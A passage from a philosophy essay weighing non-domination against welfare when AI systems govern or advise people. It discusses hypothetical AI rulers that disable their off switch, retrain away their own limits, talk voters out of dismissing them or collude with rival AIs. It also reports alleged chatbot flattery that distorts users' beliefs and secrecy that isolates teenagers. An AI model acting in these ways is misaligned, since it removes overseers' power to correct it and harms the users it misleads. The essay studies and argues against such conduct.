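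But an AI does not have to rule to cure diseases. It could advise people and let them decide, just as a doctor who knows far more than her patient still needs his consent to operate. So the fair comparison is between an AI ruler and an equally capable AI adviser. The ruler does better only where people would reject good advice, as they certainly would sometimes. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, and most governments allowed it for another fifty years or more.

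Suppose, then, that people do want the AI to rule. They still have to decide whether voters should be able to dismiss it. A ruler who cannot be dismissed is better for people when they would have dismissed a good one by mistake, and worse for them when the ruler goes bad. On the welfare test, they should give up the power of dismissal only if

*v* × *V* > *a* × *A*

where *v* is the chance that voters wrongly dismiss a good AI, *V* is what they lose before they bring it back, *a* is the chance that the AI goes bad, and *A* is the loss from being stuck with it. If *v* is 30 per cent, *V* is 10 units of welfare, *a* is 1 per cent and *A* is 1,000 units, the mistake by voters costs an expected 3 units and the bad ruler an expected 10. Voters should keep the power to dismiss it, even though they are thirty times as likely to make a mistake as the AI is to go bad. The main reason is that they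 can correct their own mistake. *V* could be much larger, though, if a dictator or a hostile AI would seize power while the good one was out of office.

The welfare test therefore favours an irremovable ruler mainly when *a* is close to zero, or when dismissing the AI would be catastrophic. Alexander's condition that the AI be "fully aligned" makes *a* close to zero. This condition serves the same purpose as the stipulation that the kindly master will never turn cruel, and is as difficult to believe.

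Another argument for handover is that the alternatives are worse. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that avoiding deference to AIs will become less and less competitive, and that people will be unable to control sufficiently capable ones. Deferring means letting AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover but thinks that, apart from not building superintelligent AI, every other plan he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last.

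Republicans have some reason to take this argument seriously, because people already live under many masters. An AI ruler could protect wives from violent husbands and populations from dictators, replacing millions of dominators with a single benevolent one. Defenders of absolute monarchy made a similar argument for kings. Republicans replied that people could protect themselves from one another through a state they controlled, without submitting to one they could not control.

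That reply assumes that such a state is still possible. If the only alternative to the AI ruler were extinction, a republican who accepted only the addition claim could consistently choose the AI, since extinction would also leave people without freedom. But people will face that choice only if someone builds a superintelligence, and governments can still try to prevent that.

### Whether alignment is a check

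An AI that is merely benevolent is in the kindly master's position, since nothing outside it would keep it benevolent. A supporter of handover could answer that masters change their minds, whereas a properly trained AI might be unable to. Pettit makes one exception to the demand for external checks, for an inner disability like the guard's phobia of dogs. Whether alignment could count as a check therefore depends on whether an AI could be similarly unable to abuse people.

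Fixing an AI's weights fixes its preferences but does not reduce its power. Pettit judges domination by asking what would happen if the power-holder's preferences were different. With fixed weights and no randomness, the same input will in principle always produce the same output, so in one sense the model cannot act otherwise. But if that were enough to rule out domination, a human master would also be no threat to freedom whenever the laws of physics settled in advance that he would be kind.

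Another kind of inability comes from character. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other", and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this sort of constraint volitional necessity. Luther was physically able to recant, but he cared too much about the truth to bring himself to do it. Training might produce an AI that is incapable of cruelty in the same way, so that no bribe or clever argument could make it cruel. This would be much more reliable than ordinary good intentions. But it would still be a very firm unwillingness, because only what the AI cares about holds it back, whereas the guard with the phobia cannot use the dogs even when he wants to.

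The closest AI equivalent of a phobia would be an inability to carry out a certain kind of plan, even if the AI came to want to. Engineers might manage this for a narrow system by leaving out knowledge it would need, but this is harder for a ruler. To prevent people from rigging elections, the AI has to know how elections are rigged, so engineers could not leave that knowledge out. The inability would also have to be very selective. Governing consists largely of interfering with people, for instance by taxing and arresting them, so the AI would need to be able to interfere justly but not unjustly. Telling the two apart takes judgement, and if the AI supplies that judgement, it keeps its discretion over when to interfere.

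Making an AI incapable of something could work better when people can define the act precisely, such as cancelling an election, altering a vote count or disabling its own off switch. A good constitution would prohibit these acts. An AI that was unable to commit them would no longer be an irremovable ruler.

Any such inability also lasts only as long as nobody retrains the system. If its developers can retrain it, they have power over everyone it governs. If the AI controls its own training, it can remove the inability itself. And an AI that builds its successors, as in Redwood Research's definition of deferring, must pass the inability on each time. Suppose each new generation has a 99 per cent chance of inheriting it intact. The chance that it survives fifty generations is then 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent.

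Current tests can show how a model behaves in the situations testers devise, but not how it would behave in all others, let alone that it is unable to behave differently.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, a reply to Alexander and others, Zhou (2026) argues that the search for a perfectly aligned ruler is hopeless. Zhou thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills struggling for control, so none of them can be fully aligned even with itself. This goes too far, since someone with many inner conflicts can still be completely reliable about not torturing people. Zhou's stronger point is that people want incompatible things, so even a ruler who loved everyone equally would have to choose between them. A permanent settlement of their disputes would therefore have permanent losers, who would be right to reject their loss of power.

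That is why even a real inability would not satisfy the control account, unless people also had an equal say in which interests the AI served and how. Alignment is well worth working on because it makes an AI less likely to want to harm people, but it does not give anyone the means to stop an AI that does want to.

### Consent, recall and rivals

Consent to an AI's rule can remove domination only if the people who give it keep some control over what follows. A man who sells himself into slavery is still a slave, even though he consented. Ulysses kept some control when he had his sailors restrain him, because they did so on his terms and for a limited time. People who told an AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" would keep no such control, because the instruction sets no terms and has no end.

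It is also unclear who would consent. Suppose that in 2040 the whole world votes on handover and 70 per cent are in favour. The other 30 per cent would live under a ruler they rejected, and by 2100 nobody under sixty would have had a vote. People who lose ordinary elections also live under governments they voted against, but they can try again a few years later. Zhou wants it on record that "I do not consent", and a single irreversible vote would give people like him no later chance to object.

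A right of recall would do much more. If voters could dismiss the AI at any time, it would resemble a very able prime minister, and on the control account it need not dominate them. But the right has to work even if the AI tries to stay in office. An AI that would step down only out of principle is in the same position as the government of 2055 that did so. Both the off switch and the process of deciding whether to use it would have to be outside the AI's control, because an AI that could talk most voters out of any complaint could stay in power without touching the switch.

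Voters must also be able to manage without the AI. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that keeping human institutions in existence is probably not enough to make taking power back possible, because the institutions would atrophy. If switching off the AI meant six months without working hospitals or food deliveries, people would put up with almost anything to avoid it. A serious right of recall would therefore require regular practice. Cities might run their own water supply and courts without the AI for a month each year, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand. This would reduce welfare somewhat every year, and a republican should accept that loss.

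Rival AIs might provide another check. Parekh expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, with none of them in charge. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose proposal Mowshowitz discusses, wants people to keep control by monitoring AIs closely and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present course. According to Mowshowitz, Barak's plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to impose one.

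Rivals restrain one another only if they are separate. Suppose three AIs share power, any one of them could protect people from the other two, and each has a 10 per cent chance of turning against people. If they turn independently, the chance that all three do so is 0.1 per cent. If they are copies of one model, whatever corrupts one will probably corrupt the others, so the chance that all three turn is close to 10 per cent. The AIs might also come to an agreement. Some writers expect advanced AIs to trust each other because they could inspect one another's code. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubts this, since developers produce today's models through training and even the models cannot interpret their own weights.

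Three independent AIs that nobody else could control would still leave people like the slave with several masters, safe only while at least one stayed kind. Competition between AIs protects people's freedom if people can switch their support from one to another, or if each person has an AI that answers to them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would reduce the power itself, so they fit the republican standard better than a promise to make the power benevolent. Someone other than the companies would need to enforce them.

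### What Americans say they want

Nobody has held a vote on handover, but pollsters have asked about it. In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research questioned slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as successes. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results:

| Position | Share of respondents |
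|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |

Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting AI "gone right". Opposition on this scale matters for consent because it suggests that voters would reject a handover in a fair vote today, but it is weaker evidence of why they are opposed. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions but did not reject living in a world run by AI. They may have been unsure, or thought such a world tolerable but not ideal.

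A respondent who cares only about welfare could easily give the republican answer and reject AI rule. Suppose she thinks AI rule would make life 10 units better if it went well and 190 units worse if it went badly. She should reject it if she puts the chance of its going badly above 5 per cent, because 10 / (10 + 190) = 0.05. Telling her that the AI is benevolent will not change her answer if she doesn't believe it.

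Many Americans expect AI that surpasses human intelligence to do more harm than good. In an earlier survey, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked whether AI that became more intelligent than humans would be "mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people", and 69 per cent chose harmful while 17 per cent chose beneficial. The technology policy think tank ITIF attacked that survey in *Polling as Propaganda* (ITIF, 2026), calling the question a science-fiction hypothetical and objecting to the prominence Blue Rose gave the answer. Even so, the answer shows that fear of bad outcomes is common enough to produce a majority against AI rule, even if people did not value independence.

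Asking about domination by name does not solve the problem. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults in which about 69 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans". But respondents might have pictured killer robots, or a polite system that never lets them say no. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about risks from advanced AI, asked people to rate reasons against developing it, the most popular included extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Extinction is a loss of welfare, while the concentration of power is close to domination.

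A better survey would adapt the experiment about the director's secret override. Two groups would read about the same prosperous country governed by an AI. The first group would be told that citizens can replace the AI by majority vote, and the second that they cannot. Both groups would say whether they would want to live there and how likely they think the AI is to start treating people badly. If people in the second group rejected the country more often than people in the first who gave the same estimate of the danger, that would be evidence that people object to the power itself.

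### The dispute over Anthropic

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also described an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that envisioned a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and several remarks by Amodei. In February he had said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he imagined a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he had also said that people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed to his many public remarks in favour of human control.

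Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions do not justify giving up self-government. His reply expresses the republican view well.

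People disagree about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubts that the 2023 slide had full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer from his writing that he supports handover, and thinks other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

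Amodei's main defence was to distinguish letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation will often save lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The distinction is sound, but the size of a task does not determine whether an AI doing it is governing. An AI that drives your car where you tell it to is doing a task, but it would be governing if it ran all the cars and could decide who was allowed to travel. An AI that distributed a country's income would also be governing, unless the people who lived on that income could change its rules or replace it.

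He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. That may be fair, but a republican would ask who could stop each company, including his. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that no public has ever voted to build AI that could replace its labour, so democratic control would have to start with the decision whether to build it. Lovely also recalls that about 1,000 Americans once helped revise the principles that Anthropic gives Claude, but the company decided what to do with their suggestions. In September Amodei told CBS that he favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments and that setting it up would be "the work of years". He had written in January that powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2027, so the oversight could come years after the AI it is meant to check.

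## Serious AI harms that involve no domination

Even if democratic governments jointly oversaw every AI system and nobody had unchecked power over anybody else, an AI system could still kill people by mistake. Such deaths are a problem for the replacement claim that only domination makes a harm serious. Amina's exclusion from credit already counts against the claim, but a defender could call that a hardship rather than a grave harm. That reply is harder to make about a death. One way to test the claim is to suppose that a grave harm occurred with every check a republican could want in place, and ask whether it would be any less grave.

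### A fatal dose

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to calculate drug doses. Independent inspectors have tested it, a board elected by patients can withdraw it, and any patient can ask for a human pharmacist instead. Ruth reads about the system's record and chooses it. Because of a rare fault that nobody knew about, it misreads a unit in her notes, and she dies of a tenfold overdose.

Ruth's death is about as serious as a harm can be, but nobody dominated her. Pettit requires a dominator to be aware of its power, and nobody can make use of a fault they haven't discovered.

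Losing one's options is not enough for domination, so it would not help a republican to answer that dying took away all her liberties. A heart attack would have done the same, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that disease and bad weather dominate people only metaphorically.

A better reply is that exposing people to a risk they cannot contest is itself domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that it is when those who impose the risk can do so at will and with impunity. In one of their examples, from March 2020, janitors at Amazon's San Francisco offices complained that contractors had sent them to clean rooms used by people with COVID-19 without telling them. If Ruth's hospital had found the fault and kept quiet, its patients would have been in a similar position. But Maheshwari and Nyholm exempt risks that people take on their own terms, as Ruth did.

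Even where this reply works, it does not explain why a death is so serious. In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Maheshwari and Nyholm can plausibly say that the company dominated her. But it had the same power over every other pedestrian in Tempe, and nearly all of them were unharmed. On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, those pedestrians had the same complaint about the risk as she did, so that complaint cannot explain why her case is so much worse than theirs.

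### Accidental extinction

Suppose a laboratory uses AI to design a vaccine that spreads by itself among wild bats, and the vaccine mutates into a disease that kills everyone on Earth. Nobody intended this or could have caused it at will.

Human extinction would be a serious harm even though it would leave nobody dominated. If the aim were only to minimize domination, an empty planet would be a complete success. Republicans can avoid this absurd result by saying that the aim is for people to enjoy non-domination, which requires them to be alive. Extinction is then terrible because it destroys free people. But this reply gives up the replacement claim, because the harm no longer consists in leaving anyone dominated. It also doesn't explain why death harms people who were never free. A plague that killed everyone on a slave plantation would harm the slaves by taking their lives, even though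 they had no freedom to lose.

The reply about risk is stronger here, because a laboratory that knows its work might be dangerous is risking the lives of eight billion people who have no say. Those people have a serious complaint even if the vaccine turns out to be harmless. But suppose the laboratory puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, or eight million expected deaths, and better containment then lowers it to one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths. If the laboratory can still run whatever experiments it likes, its power over everyone else is much the same, so the non-domination test misses most of the improvement. Extinction would also be just as bad if the world's voters had approved the experiment by a fair procedure that anyone could contest.

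Others have proposed changing the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Corey Katz argues that the usual republican theory cannot explain how we might dominate people who are not yet born, because it depends on social relationships and on choices that someone could interfere with. He thinks a theory that treats injustice between generations as domination must focus instead on unjust harm to people who cannot resist it. This would cover much environmental damage, but it changes the concept too much, because domination would then depend on harm actually done and the kindly master would no longer dominate his slave. It also would not cover all the losses from extinction, since the people whom extinction prevents from being born never exist to suffer an injustice.

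### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Levy (2026) describes the allegations in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to hurt others or commit suicide. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states also argue that OpenAI designed the chatbot to win users' trust and then abused that trust, for instance by reinforcing delusions and helping people plan mass shootings.

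Florida had brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive practices.

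OpenAI says that no system can be perfect, but that it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stronger safeguards. It told Levy that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian, that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of them use it to learn, find information, build skills or be productive. These figures are reassuring about typical users, but the lawsuits are mainly about people in crisis, who could be a small minority.

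The allegations of deception fit the republican account well. If OpenAI hid risks from its users, it misrepresented their options, which Pettit defines as interference. State attorneys general can usually sue over deceptive practices without proving that a particular customer was injured, so the law resembles the non-domination test. Arizona's allegation about secrecy also fits, because a teenager who tells nobody about his conversations is cut off from the people most likely to protect him.

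The alleged deaths and injuries, by contrast, would be just as terrible if there had been much less domination than the states allege. For example, a sixteen-year-old boy might die after following a chatbot's advice even though the company had disclosed every risk it knew of, given parents full control and submitted to strict inspection. Another company might deceive a million users, none of whom came to any harm. That would be a serious wrong, but few people would call it worse than causing the boy's death.

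### Users who defer

Most adults can stop using a chatbot whenever they like, but some come to obey it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used one Claude model to screen out irrelevant conversations and another to rate the rest. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

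The study treats people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| Type of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
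|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | None detected |
| Action | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076 per cent, or about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

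The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but one possible reason is a change in the kind of people who leave ratings.

Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. But it was not their master in the Roman sense, because they had given it this authority and could take it back, which no slave can do. The most common cause of reality distortion was Claude flattering users by emphatically agreeing with what they already believed. This is close to the opposite of mastery, since in republican writing the weak flatter the strong to stay safe. Here the flattery itself did the harm, and users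 seem to have liked it, since they gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general.

The best republican reply is that some users are no longer free to leave. In the most severe cases of dependence, people said they could not get through the day without the AI. Leaving is hard for them, and the company can change or withdraw the model whenever it likes. According to *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz raises a related worry that tailoring advice to people and reasoning with them do not sufficiently protect them from manipulation or interference by bad actors. The republican reply succeeds for heavily dependent users, though it is the company that dominates them.

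Suppose someone who could easily have written her own message sends her partner a break-up text that Claude wrote, and immediately regrets it. Users in this position told Claude things like "it wasn't me". But Claude did not dominate her, because she was free to ignore the draft. If this were domination, any bad advice that people choose to follow would be domination too. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, as when children defer to their parents.

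The welfare test also has some difficulty with these cases. Most users who adopted false beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. If a user is happier believing he is a prophet, a hedonist can object only to what the belief may lead to, such as lost friends or money. Unless knowledge counts as part of welfare, people's ability to judge for themselves may need to count separately from both welfare and non-domination.

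### Help that nobody has to give

People can also suffer because someone declines to help them. Suppose a company's AI system could design a treatment for a fatal disease that affects 400 children. Designing it would take a month of computing time, which the company sells instead. If the children die, the loss is very large under the welfare test, since they would have lived had the company decided differently. But the company has not obviously interfered with them, because it has left them with the options they already had.

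Tom O'Shea's *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* (2017) calls this kind of power "assistive arbitrary power". Republicans already treat some refusals as interference, such as when a pharmacist, for no good reason, won't sell an urgently needed medicine, or when a monopolist raises a drug's price enormously to exploit the sick. But O'Shea thinks that a clinic that denies someone extra psychotherapy, or a friend who won't drive a disabled person somewhere, is ordinarily failing to provide a benefit rather than interfering.

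One republican reply is to count more refusals as interference, but it is difficult to say which ones. Pettit remarks that his view of interference is not very different from Kolodny's, on which interference invades a person's body or property, or leaves them with worse choices than they are entitled to. If that is the standard, the families must first show that the company owes their children a treatment. Whether the company dominates them then depends on a prior moral judgement, which a non-moralised definition was supposed to avoid.

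O'Shea has a better reply. He leaves open whether the power to withhold help is strictly domination, but argues that it causes similar problems when people depend on that help for their basic needs and have few alternatives. Sick people may do whatever their helpers want for fear of being abandoned. If the company's chief executive could choose which of the 400 children to save, their parents would have good reason to flatter him. Republicans should object to this power for the same reasons they object to an employer's power to dismiss people on a whim.

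However, removing the power might not save the children. Suppose a public panel takes over the decision, and the families have an equal say in choosing its members and can contest its reasons. If the panel fairly decides to spend the month on a disease that kills 40,000 people a year, the children still die, even though no one dominates their families.

### An AI doctor that answers to no patient

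These cases refute the replacement claim, but they leave open how much non-domination should count when it conflicts with welfare. Suppose a company offers an AI doctor to a region with a million people, and it is much better at medicine than the region's physicians. Patients may refuse a treatment, but the AI decides who gets a scan, an operation or a hospital bed. The company alone sets its priorities, there is no appeal, and nobody can go elsewhere. The region has three options, with invented figures for avoidable deaths:

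- **Physicians:** Patients can get second opinions and have effective ways to complain. There are 1,000 avoidable deaths a year.
- **Unchecked AI:** The company runs the AI doctor as it likes. There are 400 avoidable deaths a year.
- **Checked AI:** Patients elect the board that sets the AI's priorities, and can appeal to a human panel. There are 450 avoidable deaths a year, because appeals cause delays and the panel sometimes overturns a correct decision.

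Strict priority for non-domination rules out the unchecked AI however many lives it would save. On a threshold rule, which is a looser version of the priority claim, non-domination wins unless it costs too many lives, say more than 500 a year. On a trade-off rule, which fits the addition claim, the region decides how many extra deaths a year it would accept to free a million people from the company's power. If that number is *D*, it should choose the unchecked AI over another option only when

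extra deaths a year under the other option > *D*

| Rule | All three options available | No checked AI | No checked AI, and the unchecked AI saves only 300 lives a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Checked AI | Physicians | Physicians |
| Threshold of 500 deaths | Checked AI | Unchecked AI | Physicians |
| Trade-off with *D* = 200 | Checked AI | Unchecked AI | Unchecked AI |
| Trade-off with *D* = 30 | Unchecked AI | Unchecked AI | Unchecked AI |
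| Welfare test alone | Unchecked AI | Unchecked AI | Unchecked AI |

If there is no checked AI, giving non-domination strict priority leads to 600 more deaths a year, and the choice would be the same if the number were 60,000. O'Shea thinks avoiding arbitrary power is a major advantage in a health policy, but denies that republicans must accept "any price in human health" for it.

The threshold rule avoids that result, but any particular threshold is hard to justify. With a threshold of 500, the region should keep its physicians if switching would save 499 lives a year and replace them if it would save 501. A defender could reply that a fixed threshold is harder to manipulate, since a company that wants to keep its power will always argue that *D* is small. This is a good reason to have patients settle *D* by a fair vote before the company makes its offer, but it doesn't justify treating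 499 and 501 lives saved so differently.

The trade-off rule is the best of the three because it has no such jump and makes people say what they would give up for non-domination. Among a million patients, the 50 extra deaths under the checked AI add one in 20,000 to each person's yearly risk of dying. That is less than half the average American's risk of dying on the roads, and many people would probably accept it to have a say in their own medical care. Keeping the physicians instead of using the unchecked AI adds about one in 1,700, which far fewer people would accept.

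Less burdensome checks would make the choice easier. The legal scholar Stephen Latham, whom O'Shea quotes, jokes that non-domination "will take a lot of evenings", meaning citizens would have to spend their free time in meetings. O'Shea answers that some protections, such as a wider choice of providers, need little or no public participation. He also recommends "crisis cards", on which people who may have psychotic episodes agree with their care team in advance when staff may override their wishes. An AI doctor could follow similar instructions from every patient. If such checks protected patients just as well and led to 5 extra deaths a year instead of 50, the checked AI would be the better choice for any *D* above 5.
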